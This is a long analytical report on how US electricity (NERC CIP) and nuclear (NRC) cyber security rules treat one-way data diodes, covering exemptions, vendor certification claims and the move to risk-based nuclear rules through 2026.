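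These numbers are hard to interpret because an installation may be one device or a whole site, and one company may have many. For scale, FERC estimated in 2026 that 1,673 companies and public bodies in the United States had to comply with the CIP standards. About 400 of them, probably those with medium- or high-impact systems, would have new paperwork under the latest revision. Owl's figure would be respectable if it meant 100 utilities, but it may mean far fewer.

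Jensen provides the only figures from utilities themselves, taken from a discussion in a working group of the North American Transmission Forum, an association of transmission companies. Of the companies that responded, thirteen had substations with no external routable connectivity, four had installed a diode in a substation, and ten were interested in doing so. The group was small and its members had chosen to discuss the subject, so the proportions across the whole industry are probably lower.

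Even so, going by the figures, it appears that in 2021, five years after version 5 took effect, many more substations had no link than had a one-way link. Price was evidently one reason. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, was considering laboratory tests of diodes at the time, and according to Jensen it was looking for affordable products that a utility could install in large numbers. A utility may have one or two big power plants but hundreds of substations, and at $100,000 per site, equipping them all would cost tens of millions of dollars.

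WAPA itself was only planning to pilot a diode, first in a laboratory and then in a substation. The pilot would start with data that helps engineers locate faults along a line.

### Less connected, and less watched

Critics object that the wording rewards utilities for knowing less about their own equipment, and WAPA's experience supports them. Many of its substations had no external routable connectivity, so Jensen said the agency could not get fault records, precisely timed measurements of the grid's moment-to-moment behaviour, or security monitoring of the control equipment from them. Without that monitoring, an intruder would be harder to notice, although the lack of connectivity would also make it harder to get in.

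Alrich had suggested adding outside security services, which watch a company's network for signs of attack, to NERC's list of technologies that the rules discouraged. One regional auditor told him that, as far as he knew, no American utility with important systems under CIP used such a service to monitor or manage its perimeter. The auditor's region had ordered one utility to give up its service, although he believed the service made the utility more secure. The obstacle in this case was the rules on staff access, not external routable connectivity, because the utility would have had to vet every employee of the security firm who could reach its information.

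A more basic difficulty is that the exemption covers risks a diode does not address. Of the 35 parts that no longer apply when a utility installs a diode, 15 concern staff and 11 concern physical security. A diode does not stop a dismissed employee who still has a key, or a visitor who wanders into the control room unescorted. NERC may have reasoned that a system nobody can reach from outside is less attractive to attackers, or that utilities should first spend money where attackers can reach many sites at once. Both are plausible reasons to give such a system lower priority, but it would still need locks.

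Diodes partly address the critics' objection. Operators can do less remotely with a diode than with a firewall, but at the many substations that had no link, a diode gives them fault records, measurements and security logs without losing the exemption. WAPA wanted its pilot for this reason. The objection therefore applies more strongly to utilities that removed their links altogether than to those that installed one-way hardware.

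### Internal monitoring under CIP-015-1

The same definition decides who must comply with NERC's newest CIP standard, CIP-015-1, which covers monitoring traffic inside the perimeter. FERC approved the standard in Order 907, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), which took effect on 2 September 2025. *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, a marketing article by Dutta for the vendor OPSWAT, gives September 2028 and September 2030 as the deadlines for utilities to comply.

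The standard requires a utility to monitor its internal network for unusual activity and evaluate what it finds, to keep the data connected with that activity, and to protect the data so that an intruder cannot delete it. FERC had asked for this in 2023 because the existing standards concentrated on keeping attackers out and did not require utilities to watch what an intruder, or a vendor with legitimate access, did once inside.

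CIP-015-1 covers all high-impact systems, but it covers medium-impact systems only if they have external routable connectivity. The definition of that term, which FERC printed in a footnote to the order, still includes the word "bi-directional". A diode therefore takes a medium-impact system out of scope if the system has no other two-way routable link, but a high-impact control centre stays in scope even with a diode.

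This is the hardest of the diode exemptions to defend on security grounds. FERC's argument was about attackers who are already inside or whom the utility trusts. A diode does not stop them, so a plant behind one still has the gap FERC described. The diode's one advantage here is that, as with Havex, malicious code inside the plant gets no instructions through the link.

A plant with a diode could still monitor its network, and more easily than a site with no link. Owl and OPSWAT both advertise diodes for sending logs or copies of network traffic to analysts elsewhere. Analysts who see something alarming have to telephone the plant, because they cannot isolate a machine remotely. But this monitoring is optional for a medium-impact plant, and the rule gives a company that wants to save money a reason not to do it.

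FERC considered the standard incomplete for a different reason. It covers only networks inside the perimeter, and FERC had also wanted it to cover systems outside that control electronic or physical access, because an attacker who took over one of those could enter as a trusted user. FERC gave NERC 12 months from the order's effective date, until September 2026, to extend monitoring to those systems, but did not ask it to add medium-impact systems that lack external routable connectivity.

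### The virtualisation standards of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 FERC approved the largest revision of the CIP standards since version 5. It was meant to let utilities use virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. The older standards assumed that each computer was a separate physical machine. The revision covers 11 revised standards, four new definitions and 18 revised definitions, including that of external routable connectivity (FERC, 2026).

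The revision preserved the advantage of one-way links, because the old and new definitions both require a "bi-directional routable protocol connection". NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), the final draft from three months before NERC filed the package with FERC, shows both wordings. The old definition concerned access to a system from a device "outside of its associated Electronic Security Perimeter", while the new one concerns access "through its Electronic Security Perimeter".

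NERC's *CIP Definitions and Exemptions Technical Rationale* (2022) explains that NERC made the change to accommodate zero-trust networks. In these networks, software checks each connection separately instead of trusting everything within a boundary, so "inside" and "outside" lose much of their meaning. NERC's reason for the change did not involve the direction of the connection.

One-way links even benefited slightly when NERC added "bi-directional" to its definition of interactive remote access, which covers people who log in to protected systems from elsewhere. A plant that lets the turbine manufacturer's engineer view its control screens through a diode can now cite the definition itself to show that the engineer does not have interactive remote access.

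The new definitions treat serial links less favourably. Interactive remote access now includes a connection that the utility converts from a routable protocol to a non-routable one. The equipment that converts it counts as an access control system, even if no perimeter protects the device behind it. This closes much of the loophole around converters and makes a diode more attractive to a utility that only needs to send data out.

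The rule for the perimeter is now less specific. The previous standard required external routable connectivity to pass through an access point. Its replacement, CIP-005-8, requires a utility to permit "only needed routable communications" through the perimeter and deny all others, but lets the utility choose how. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) presents this as a move from prescribing a method to stating an objective. Because the new wording refers to routable communications in general, a plant whose diode link carries IP may have to show that the data it sends is needed. That would be a small burden, since the plant presumably bought the diode to send that data.

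Virtualisation fits poorly with data diodes because a diode has to stand between two physical machines. If a utility runs its control and business software on the same server, only software separates them, and there is no cable to make one-way. A utility that wants both virtualisation and a diode has to keep separate hardware on each side of the diode and virtualise only within each side. FERC confirmed that utilities may do this, since the revision does not require virtualisation and the traditional perimeter remains an acceptable model.

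The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but utilities have until 1 July 2028 to comply. *The Lighthouse*, an advice column from the regional body ReliabilityFirst, confirms that deadline for the standard on low-impact systems. Utilities can also switch early, on a date 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect. The first of these dates was 26 November 2026.

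## Who decided that a data diode was good enough

Neither the NRC nor NERC kept a list of approved data diodes. Alrich (2016) wrote in *What Products are Compliant with NERC CIP?* that neither NERC nor anyone it had authorised issued product certifications.

The evidence for the NRC is less direct. Its guidance and the industry's template name data diodes as a type of device but don't specify a make or model, and NRC reviewers approved plans rather than equipment. Waterfall Security Solutions' *Waterfall Security Technology*, a web page on the company's products, lists certifications from French, South Korean and Singaporean schemes. The only thing it claims from the NRC is the exemption for sites with one-way protection. The company would surely have advertised an NRC approval if it had one.

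The company that bought a diode therefore decided whether it was good enough, and the regulator might examine that decision afterwards.

### Accepting a diode at a nuclear plant

Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2010 template, if a plant has promised a data diode between its historian and the business network, the plant's cyber security assessment team is responsible for assessing it.

The licensee first specifies what the gateway has to do, such as which data it must carry, in which direction and from which database. Under the template, the team also records any available security requirements for each critical digital asset. These include what the vendor must do to protect the product's integrity, how to install the product securely, and its known vulnerabilities.

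Next come the procurement controls in Appendix E of the template:

- **Supply chain (11.2).** The licensee uses trusted distribution paths, validates the vendor, and requires tamper-proof products or tamper-evident seals.
- **Trustworthiness (11.3).** The product must meet "defined levels of trustworthiness", and its software developers must use quality and validation methods that reduce flaws.
- **Security capabilities (11.4).** The licensee takes account of new threats and new protective methods when it buys equipment.
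- **Developer testing (11.5).** The developer writes a security test plan, carries it out and documents the results. The product must meet its security requirements and contain no known malicious code or known testable vulnerabilities. The licensee reviews and approves the plan and the results.
- **Licensee testing (11.6).** Before installation, the licensee tests the device, for example offline on comparable equipment, to make sure that it will not disrupt the plant's critical assets.

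These controls let the licensee decide much of how to vet a gateway. The template does not define the levels of trustworthiness or explain how to validate a vendor. The vendor tests its own product for security, while the licensee's test before installation mainly checks whether the gateway would interfere with the plant. A separate control requires tests of how hard it would be to get around an asset's protections, and suggests penetration testing and independent verification. One licensee might therefore pay a laboratory to attack the gateway, while another might rely largely on the vendor's test report.

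Installing the gateway is a change to the plant, so it also goes through design control. The licensee first analyses how the change would affect the security of the connected equipment. The plant's engineers then install the gateway under their usual procedures and record the new configuration. If they find a problem afterwards, they enter it in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for tracking faults until someone fixes them.

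The assessment team must also check its drawings against the plant itself. In a "walk-down", team members physically trace the connections into and out of a critical asset to their end points, and examine the configuration and effectiveness of any firewalls or data diodes along the way. Where they cannot follow a cable, they may use an electronic test, but they must justify the technique and wait for a scheduled outage if the test might disrupt operations. The walk-down is probably the most valuable step for a diode, because it can reveal a forgotten second link that would let an attacker bypass the device.

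The licensee keeps the resulting records on site for NRC inspectors. The inspectors compare the network with the approved plan after installation, so they do not choose between products. If a plant deferred the purchasing controls, as D.C. Cook did, some procurement records might date from years after the purchase.

### Accepting a diode at a utility

The CIP standards required even less of the product. Alrich explains that they regulate what a utility does with its equipment and do not require the equipment to have particular features. The logging rule, for instance, applies only as far as a device is capable of logging, so a utility does not have to replace a device that cannot keep logs. Under other rules, a utility can keep an inadequate device if it files a Technical Feasibility Exception, but filing takes enough work that buyers prefer a product that doesn't need one.

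For most of the period when utilities were adopting diodes, auditors therefore checked what kind of outside link remained after installation, not the brand of diode.

Since 1 October 2020, CIP-013, the supply-chain standard, has required utilities to write a plan for assessing vendors and products, have a senior manager approve it, and follow it for each purchase. The standard originally covered high- and medium-impact BES Cyber Systems, and a later version added the equipment that controls electronic access to them, which probably includes a gateway. According to NERC's *Frequently Asked Questions Supply Chain* (2021), most utilities used two questionnaires, one for the vendor and one for the product or service.

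The utility must then address the risks it has identified. It can accept them only if its analysis shows that no other reasonable mitigation is available. If the gateway vendor refuses to report security incidents, for example, the utility can monitor government and industry alerts. Before installing the gateway's software, the utility must verify where the software came from and that nobody has altered it, if the vendor offers a way to do so.

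At the audit, the utility lists every purchase the standard covers. The auditors take a sample and ask for complete records of how the utility applied its plan to each purchase in it, so they may never look at the assessment of the gateway. If they do, they want dated records showing that the utility followed its own process, in which the utility itself has defined how much risk is acceptable. A signed contract is not enough by itself, and the auditors generally do not accept a vendor's written assurance as the main evidence that software is authentic.

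Utilities asked NERC for a simpler method, saying that they could not afford to audit all their suppliers and that the suppliers could not host an audit by every customer. NERC replied that a utility could use certificates and outside assessments as part of its analysis but must demonstrate their effectiveness. When asked which certifiers it would reject, NERC named none and gave much the same answer.

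In 2026 NERC was revising the standard. NERC's *Project 2025-06 FAQ Document* (2026) explains that a utility's assessment of a product would cover every unit that the utility uses in systems subject to the standard. A utility that wants the same gateway at 20 sites would need only one assessment, but a neighbouring utility would have to do its own.

### "NERC-approved"

Vendors had been claiming NERC's approval since before there was much of a market for diodes. Control Global's *Control systems are NERC Compliant* (2009), subtitled "buyer beware", quotes a trade magazine's statement that a Siemens control system was "fully compliant" with CIP-002 to CIP-009. No product can be, because CIP-002 requires the utility itself to identify its critical equipment and CIP-008 requires it to plan for incidents.

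Owl Cyber Defense's *NERC CIP Compliance*, a brochure from June 2019, goes further, stating that NERC has approved Owl's data diodes for network segmentation and one-way data transfer. It has a section headed "NERC-Approved Data Diode Applications". NERC had no procedure for such an approval. The phrase may come from CAN-0024, but that notice concerned a class of equipment, not Owl's products, and had lapsed three years earlier.

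The brochure also matches Owl's diodes to the five parts of the perimeter requirement in CIP-005. These claims are more useful than the word "approved" because a buyer can compare them with the standard.

| Part | What the utility must do | Owl's claim | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Keep networked equipment inside a defined perimeter | The diode creates the perimeter | Partly: the utility defines the perimeter, and the diode protects one crossing |
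| 1.2 | Route external routable connectivity through an access point | The diode eliminates this connectivity | Yes, if there is no other two-way routable link |
| 1.3 | Allow traffic through an access point only for a stated reason | The diode blocks inbound traffic, and staff can configure outbound permissions | Yes for inbound traffic, but the utility must still justify what it sends out |
| 1.4 | Authenticate dial-up users where technically feasible | The modem moves outside the perimeter | Yes, if no modem remains inside |
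| 1.5 | Detect malicious traffic in both directions | Nothing enters, and the diode accepts outbound data only from authorised sources | Partly: an authorised source can still send malicious data |

Owl's answer to part 1.2, that a utility with a diode needs no access point, is hard to reconcile with its answer to part 1.3, that the diode is the access point. A real approval from NERC would presumably have settled which answer was right.

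Owl also says its diodes cut the administrative burden of compliance by "up to 30-40%", but that figure looks more like the share of requirements removed than a measure of the work saved.

Alrich was willing to accept a more modest claim, that a product's features help a utility meet a particular requirement. Vendors still prefer the broader claim. A March 2026 article on OPSWAT's *NERC CIP* page, for example, promises utilities a "fast pass to compliance."

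### What the vendors' evidence was worth

The strongest evidence vendors offered was certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory tests a product against a document called a security target. The vendor normally writes the target, so a buyer has to read it to find out what the laboratory tested. The assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thoroughly evaluators examined the product, not how much of it they examined.

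Waterfall Security Solutions' *WF-600 Waterfall-Security Unidirectional Security Gateway Security Target* (2024) claims EAL4 with additions, including an advanced search for vulnerabilities. It covers a transmitting circuit board, a receiving circuit board and the hardware manual. The boards' only security objective is to let information flow from the sending network to the receiving network and never back. The target excludes the computers attached to the boards and the software that copies historians and imitates industrial protocols.

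The boards have no management or auditing functions, so a nuclear plant would have to get the logging and malware detection in NEI's template from the excluded software or another product. The certificate is evidence that data flows only one way, but not that the rest of the gateway meets the template.

Waterfall Security Solutions claims more in its marketing. It says there is "physically no way to transmit cyber-attacks through" one of its gateways and that the certification proves this "to a high degree of confidence". Yet the company's security target lists an attack from the sending network on the receiving network as a threat. Waterfall relies partly on filtering to stop such attacks, and the security target excludes the filter from the evaluation. At a power plant, such an attack would travel outwards to the business network, so the exaggeration matters more for the office computers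 than for the reactor.

Vendors also cited laboratory tests. Waterfall lists assessments by the Idaho National Laboratory, with a Department of Homeland Security test bed, and by Digital Bond Labs, a private firm. Outside tests are better evidence than a vendor's own account, but a buyer would need the report to learn which version the lab tested and what it tried.

Military approval is good evidence that the hardware works. Fox-IT's *Fox DataDiode* advertises NATO certificates and an EAL7+ rating, and presents the device as a way to stop secrets leaking. The same hardware can protect a plant if the owner reverses it, so that data can leave the plant but not enter. A NATO certificate is much weaker evidence that the accompanying software will copy a turbine database correctly.

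Reference customers are more useful for learning whether the software loses records, because plant staff who have run it for years know. Owl's brochure describes four of its "hundreds of deployments" in North America but does not name the customers. In one, at a gas-fired plant, an Owl diode with a built-in modem let staff elsewhere continue to collect turbine data by telephone. A prospective buyer would have to ask Owl for the plant's name to check the story, and even a satisfied customer could not tell whether the diode had ever stopped an attack.

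### What a buyer can check

A buyer can check much of the one-way guarantee by inspecting the hardware. On the WF-600, a metal wall separates the transmitting and receiving sides of the cabinet, and all connections between the sides run across the front panel, so a buyer can see that a single fibre joins them. Waterfall also sells the two halves in separate cabinets, which makes it easier to rule out a hidden electrical connection. The company recommends a separate power source for each side.

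The buyer can also confirm that the unit is the version the evaluators examined. The security target identifies the pair of boards as part WF-600-TC, revision F, and any change to either board changes the part number or revision. Waterfall advises customers to compare the part and serial numbers on the shipping document with the labels on the equipment.

Visual checks cannot show what is on the circuit boards. The transmitting side should contain a laser and the receiving side only a light sensor, but few utilities could verify this from the circuitry. They could send test traffic from the business side and check that none reaches the plant. This would reveal a wrongly installed unit, but probably not a deliberately hidden channel. The laboratory evaluation gives buyers assurance about the hardware that they could not easily get themselves.

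The evaluation depends on three assumptions: that the gateway and its fibre are in a locked area, that the people with access to them will not try to defeat the device, and that no other channel connects the two networks. A laboratory cannot check these assumptions, but a nuclear plant can complement the certificate by checking them through its physical security, its insider programme and the walk-down.

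The software is the hardest part for a buyer to judge, and it can cause problems even when data flows only in the right direction. One of the gateway's two computers runs the vendor's programs inside the protected network, so an infected update, as with Havex, could do harm there without crossing the diode. An ordinary software fault could leave old readings on the business network's replica, where engineers might mistake them for current ones.

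### What an industrial product certificate could add

Certification to ISA/IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control security, covers some of what the Common Criteria evaluation left out. The family has separate parts for a vendor's development methods and for the security features of its products. Briggs, Muehrcke and colleagues (2024) compared these standards with NERC's in *NERC CIP and ISA/IEC 62443 Comparative Analysis*. They had an interest in the result, since one of the organisations behind the paper is an alliance run by the International Society of Automation, which develops the ISA/IEC standards.

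They found that 62 of roughly 150 CIP requirement parts depend on how a utility configures its systems, and that product certification could verify the technical capabilities for 59 of those 62, or 95%. The other three concern an intermediate computer for remote logins, encryption of those logins, and the loss of communication between control centres. The first two no longer apply to a medium-impact power plant whose only outside link is a diode, and the third applies only to control centres, so these gaps would matter little to a typical buyer of diodes.

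The 59 parts are 95% of the technical requirements but about 39% of all the CIP parts. The rest include background checks, visitor escorts and incident plans, which no product certificate can cover.

Even for the 59, a certificate shows only what a product can do. One rule in the comparison allows a low-impact site only the electronic access that the utility determines it needs. Briggs and colleagues match this rule with features such as network segmentation. A certified gateway can separate two networks, but the certifier cannot know which data a particular plant needs to send.

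Briggs and colleagues make their strongest claim about purchasing. They conclude that certification of a vendor's development methods can verify 100% of the CIP-013 controls, but acknowledge in a footnote that aspects of two of the six controls, both about the vendor's access to the utility's systems, come under a different 62443 standard for service providers. They consider the certificate a possible "proxy" for the procurement part of the risk assessment. NERC is more cautious and accepts it as one input to an assessment for which the utility remains responsible.

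Certification could still have helped buyers of gateways. The development standard covers how a vendor tests for vulnerabilities, protects its software from tampering and delivers patches, all of which matter for the software that Waterfall's security target excludes. The product standard includes features that CIP does not require, such as a check that nobody has altered a computer's start-up software. A small utility without specialists could reasonably trust an accredited laboratory on these points more than its own questionnaire.

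### The government list for national security systems

The US government does keep a list for its own classified networks. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing by Adam, describes the rules for products that connect networks at different security levels. The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, under the National Security Agency's authority, runs the testing programme and maintains a baseline of evaluated products. A product must be on the baseline before anyone can deploy it. The office also has separate technical requirements for one-way taps and diodes.

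An agency that needs such a link first looks for a listed product. If none is suitable, it can pay for changes to an existing product, which then has to go back to a certified laboratory. As a last resort, it can commission a new one, which Adam estimates will take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars. The office updates its requirements every year. Each installation also has its own on-site security assessment and is re-accredited annually.

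With a central list, one demanding evaluation serves every buyer, and the evaluators can see classified information about attackers that a utility cannot. Under NERC's system, each buyer repeats much of the work, and buyers may not hear about problems that others find. When utilities asked what would happen if an audit revealed risks in a certifier that other companies also used, NERC answered only that this "may prompt additional internal control discussions".

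On the other hand, a requirement to use listed products would probably have slowed the spread of diodes. Nuclear licensees had less than two years to build their boundaries after the NRC approved their plans, less time than Adam estimates it takes to develop a new product. Vendors also had to support many kinds of historian and industrial protocol, and a laboratory test for every change would have delayed that work and raised prices. Without a list, a company could buy from a new supplier. In principle, a utility could have built something like Story and den Besten's $70 diode, although it would have had to assess the open-source software itself.

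Leaving the decision to buyers was reasonable for the one-way hardware, because the main claim about it is simple and a competent engineer can check much of it. It was less satisfactory for the gateway software, which is more complicated, changes more often and runs inside the protected network. Requiring an independent evaluation of that software, while still letting buyers choose the product, would have addressed the weakest part of the system and cost less than a full government list. Plants would still have needed the walk-down, just as national security agencies need their site assessments, because laboratory testing cannot reveal an extra cable installed on site.

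## The move to risk-based nuclear rules, 2014 to 2026

By 2014 nuclear plants were supposed to have their network boundaries in place, and the industry's main complaint about 10 CFR 73.54 was about the equipment behind them. That year the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule, arguing that it covered too many devices with no bearing on radiological safety. The NRC did not change the rule's scope, but it has since written an alternative for new reactors, 10 CFR 73.110. Under this alternative, a company first works out what harm a cyber attack on its plant could do, then protects only the equipment relevant to that harm. A data diode clearly fits this approach, but some reactors could do without one.

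### The 2014 petition

The case for narrowing the cyber rule is that it covers more than the NRC's regulation on guards and barriers, 10 CFR 73.55. That regulation requires a plant to protect against significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. The cyber rule requires it to protect every system associated with safety, security or emergency functions, along with the systems that support them. It therefore covers a computer that staff would use to notify county officials of an accident, although no attack on that computer could damage the reactor.

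Each device of this kind took staff time. An engineer might spend a week documenting the password settings of a notification computer instead of working on the system that shuts down the reactor.

The incidents at Davis-Besse and Browns Ferry had shown, however, that the wide scope had a purpose. An attack on emergency communications could make an accident worse, even though it cannot start one.

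The NRC and the industry reduced the burden through guidance instead. NEI had already tried to settle the scope in NEI 10-04, a 2012 guide to identifying the systems that fall under the rule. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71, says the agency accepted NEI 10-04 with two exceptions. NEI had wrongly left out computers in the plants' security programmes, and its wording could have led a licensee to leave out the digital equipment technicians use to test and maintain safety systems. The second exception mattered because a technician's laptop bypasses any diode at the boundary.

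In March 2017, NEI issued an addendum to NEI 08-09 that dealt with links that had to stay two-way, such as the guards' telephones. Its August 2017 edition of NEI 13-10 simplified how plants applied controls to their critical digital assets. These changes reduced licensees' work on many devices, but the rule's four categories of function stayed the same.

The 2022 draft also explains how the NRC interprets the rule's "high assurance" requirement. In a decision about mock attacks on nuclear plants, the Commission had stated that high assurance means the same as "reasonable assurance" when the agency decides how much regulation is appropriate. Reasonable assurance is the ordinary standard in nuclear safety, so licensees do not have to meet a higher standard for their networks than for their reactors.

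### Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1

The NRC published a draft revision of its 2010 guide in August 2018. It published a second draft in March 2022 to take account of newer industry documents, and issued the final version on 13 February 2023.

The 2010 guide allowed data to flow only outwards, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. The NRC's notice of the final revision, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), lists clearer guidance on defence in depth, references to the industry's guides, and lessons from inspections and real attacks. It announces no change in the direction of flow. The 2022 draft also keeps the basic structure, a layered network combined with a set of controls.

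Any change would have had little effect on plants already running. The NRC stated that issuing the revision would not impose new requirements on them, so they remained bound by the plans in their licences.

Revision 1 has more effect on which devices need protection. It defines an "adverse impact" as a direct harmful effect on a protected function, such as a loss of reliability or of the ability to call for help. The NRC does not count an attack on a support system as having an adverse impact if it only causes a safety system to operate as designed and no radiological sabotage results. For example, an attacker who cuts the power to a valve that closes safely when it loses power might force an expensive shutdown, but would not cause the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent.

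### A rule that starts from the harm

On 30 March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors of any technology. Plants licensed under Part 53 may follow either the 2009 cyber rule or the new 10 CFR 73.110. The same month, the agency published a guide to 10 CFR 73.110, Regulatory Guide 5.96, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

Drake (2026), in slides for Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, traces a shift in nuclear cyber security from protecting assets to protecting functions, and then to designing the plant so that attacks do less harm. Section 73.110 reflects this shift. It requires protection against attacks that could have either of two consequences:

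- **Radiological sabotage.** The attack impairs digital equipment that prevents a release of radioactive material above the NRC's dose limits for people off the site.
- **Physical intrusion.** The attack impairs digital equipment that the plant needs to meet its physical security requirements, such as the alarms that detect an intruder.

The NRC already uses these dose limits to judge reactor designs. For a person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area, the limit is 25 rem in any two-hour period after a release begins, roughly 40 times what an average American receives from all sources in a year.

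| | 10 CFR 73.54 | 10 CFR 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Systems with safety, security or emergency functions, and their support systems | Two consequences of an attack |
| Equipment to protect | Whatever performs or supports those functions | Whatever could contribute to either consequence |
| Turbine controls | Protected if they can affect reactivity | Analysed, but protected only if they could contribute to either consequence |
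| Data diodes in the guidance | An example of a deterministic boundary | An example of a passive way to deny access |

In June 2026 the NRC published DG-5103, a draft revision of Regulatory Guide 5.96 that describes an acceptable three-tier analysis of the whole facility, its functions and its individual systems. A licensee stops once it can show that no cyber attack could produce either consequence. If it skips the analysis of the facility and its functions, it can follow the requirements of the 2009 rule instead.

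### The facility: removing the consequence

At the facility level, the licensee works out what would happen if an attacker had already succeeded. It assumes that the attacker can make digital equipment fail or misbehave, including in ways that the plant's safety analysis does not cover. It must consider at least a loss of control over the chain reaction, excess pressure, a loss of coolant, fires, electrical faults and rotating machinery that breaks apart.

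If one of these events could exceed the dose limits, the company can change the design. It might add a passive cooling system, which works without pumps or power, or an analogue device that shuts down the reactor regardless of what the computers do. It can also change the design to prevent a cyberattack from helping an intruder, for example by using a barrier that does not depend on electronic detection.

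The NRC warns that a simple device can still have a digital weakness. In its example, a supplier's compromised software causes a digital calibration tool to set an analogue system wrongly.

The analysis also favours the licensee because it does not have to consider a cyber attack combined with explosives or with physical tampering of analogue or fail-safe equipment. An attacker with help inside the plant might combine them, so the result depends on guards and staff screening to keep people away from the devices the analysis relies on.

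If neither consequence is possible, the licensee needs only a small cyber programme, in which it trains staff, manages cyber risks, checks planned changes, reviews its plan and keeps records. The draft is not entirely consistent about how small the programme can be. In one place the NRC would limit the cyber security plan to documenting the risk analysis, but in another it expects the plan and the network architecture to maintain the protective design features, and expects controls on suppliers. Either way, the plant would no longer need a diode to prevent a radiological release.

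### The functions: denying access

When the design cannot rule out the harm, the draft requires the licensee to consider how an attacker could reach the functions involved through physical access, wired connections, wireless connections or portable media. It treats the supply chain separately. The licensee must also assume that an attack succeeds as soon as the attacker gains access, so it cannot count a strong password on the reactor's controls as protection at this stage.

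To count, an additional measure must deny access without any action by plant staff or a digital system. A firewall does not qualify because it is a digital system. The NRC gives data diodes as an example of a measure that does, along with unidirectional taps, which copy network traffic without letting any back in. It also accepts bans on wireless equipment and remote access, and locations that attackers cannot enter.

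This test serves the same purpose as the word "deterministic" in NEI's 2010 template, but the NRC has given a clearer reason for it. Under the draft, the system-level analysis becomes optional once the plant has closed the routes an attacker would need, so the diode can help the plant avoid that analysis altogether. This could save much more work than an exemption from 21 firewall requirements.

A diode cannot achieve this alone, however, and portable media are probably the hardest route to close. Under a strict reading of the test, licensees would get no credit for scanning kiosks like those Pilgrim used, because the kiosks are digital systems that staff have to operate. But in the next paragraph of the draft, the NRC also allows technical and administrative controls that restrict access or detect unauthorised access, so licensees could argue that the kiosks should count.

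The draft also casts doubt on NEI's 2017 argument that the diode on one side of the plant process computer protects safety equipment with a two-way link to the computer's other side. The draft assumes that attacks succeed immediately, so if an infected laptop can reach the process computer, the attacker also gets into whatever the computer can control. An intrusion detection system on the two-way link would not count as passive protection, and the plant would have to justify it at the system level.

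### The systems: active controls

At the system level, the licensee works out the technical steps of each remaining attack and chooses controls to interrupt them. The controls include monitoring, response procedures and the familiar restrictions on passwords, accounts and software. The licensee can choose them from the NRC's or NEI's lists or from an international standard.

The licensee may also grade its systems by how critical they are. It considers every control on its list for the most critical systems and has some discretion for the least critical. Systems with no critical role need no controls, although the NRC recommends some. This grading addresses much of the complaint behind the 2014 petition, because a plant of the older type has to account for each control on each critical digital asset.

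It would also help with emergency telephones, which have to work in both directions. If the emergency plan describes another means of communication that is independent and not open to the same attack, the licensee can treat the ordinary telephone system as noncritical. The licensee then does not need to fit that system into an architecture designed for one-way data.

Diodes remain useful at this level. A licensee can cite the protection its network architecture provides to justify leaving out a control. The NRC also suggests using diodes to keep a network's logical boundary within its physical boundary, so that no part of the network extends beyond the locked room. It says a security operations centre could monitor the plant's systems continuously, but warns that the centre's connections may give attackers a new route in. A diode would let the centre receive data without creating that route.

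### When a reactor could do without a diode

Suppose a company designs a small reactor that cools itself by natural circulation after a shutdown. Gravity drops the control rods into the core when the power fails, a mechanical stop limits how fast the motors can withdraw them, and an analogue sensor triggers a shutdown if the core gets too hot. The company models an attacker controlling every computer on the site and finds that the highest dose at the site boundary would be 2 rem.

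The reactor has passed the radiological part of the analysis. The company may connect its control network to the business network through a firewall and let the turbine manufacturer log in to diagnose faults. It might still want a diode to protect its investment, since an attacker could shut down the plant or wreck the turbine without causing a radiation dose near 25 rem. The NRC's rule would let the company decide whether to install one.

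The security network needs a separate analysis. If the site relies on digital cameras and alarms, an attacker could disable them to help intruders. The company might then put a diode between the alarm system and the business network, even though it has none on the reactor's controls. It could avoid needing that diode by designing physical security that does not rely on digital equipment.

Suppose that ten years later the company replaces the analogue temperature sensor with a digital one that is cheaper to maintain. An attacker who controlled both the sensor and the rods might prevent a shutdown. The company has to analyse the change before making it. If the modelled dose now exceeds the limit, the company must restore an independent protection or deny access to the new sensor, and a diode could then be the cheapest solution.

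A large reactor that needs powered pumps to remove heat after a shutdown would have more difficulty at the facility level and would probably still need a one-way boundary or an air gap around its safety systems.

Remote operation most changes the case for diodes, because commands cannot travel inwards through an outward-pointing diode. Some companies may want staff at one site to run reactors at several others. The NRC's draft allows remote and autonomous operation, but only if an attacker could not use the wired or wireless links for any stage of a harmful scenario. A company could meet this condition most easily by designing the reactor so that even a malicious command could not cause a large radioactive release.

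Most of the savings from such a design would come from the controls on individual assets, with the diode itself a minor part. But the design requires someone to judge whether an accident model covers every way computers could go wrong, which is much harder than tracing a diode's fibre. The NRC expects evidence such as modelling and tests, and the licensee must revisit the analysis as threats change.

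### The 2026 proposal

On 26 June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a rule called "Modernizing Security Requirements" to carry out Executive Order 14300. In that order, issued in May 2025, President Trump directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules and respond to "credible risks". The public had until 27 July to comment.

The main cyber change would let new applicants under Parts 50 and 52, the two older licensing systems, choose to follow 10 CFR 73.110. The NRC describes this as an option for new applicants, so operating plants would apparently stay under the 2009 rule. The change would also separate the periodic review of a plant's cyber programme from its physical security review.

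The accompanying revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 would matter more to existing plants. The NRC lists the draft, DG-5085, in *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026). According to the agency's summary, it would remove about 19% of the controls, focus on safety and security instead of general good practice, and let licensees take credit for other protections they already use. If that percentage applies to the NRC's earlier count of about 147 controls, the revision would remove about 28. A plant with 1,000 critical digital assets would then have to consider up to 119,000 combinations of asset and control instead of 147,000.

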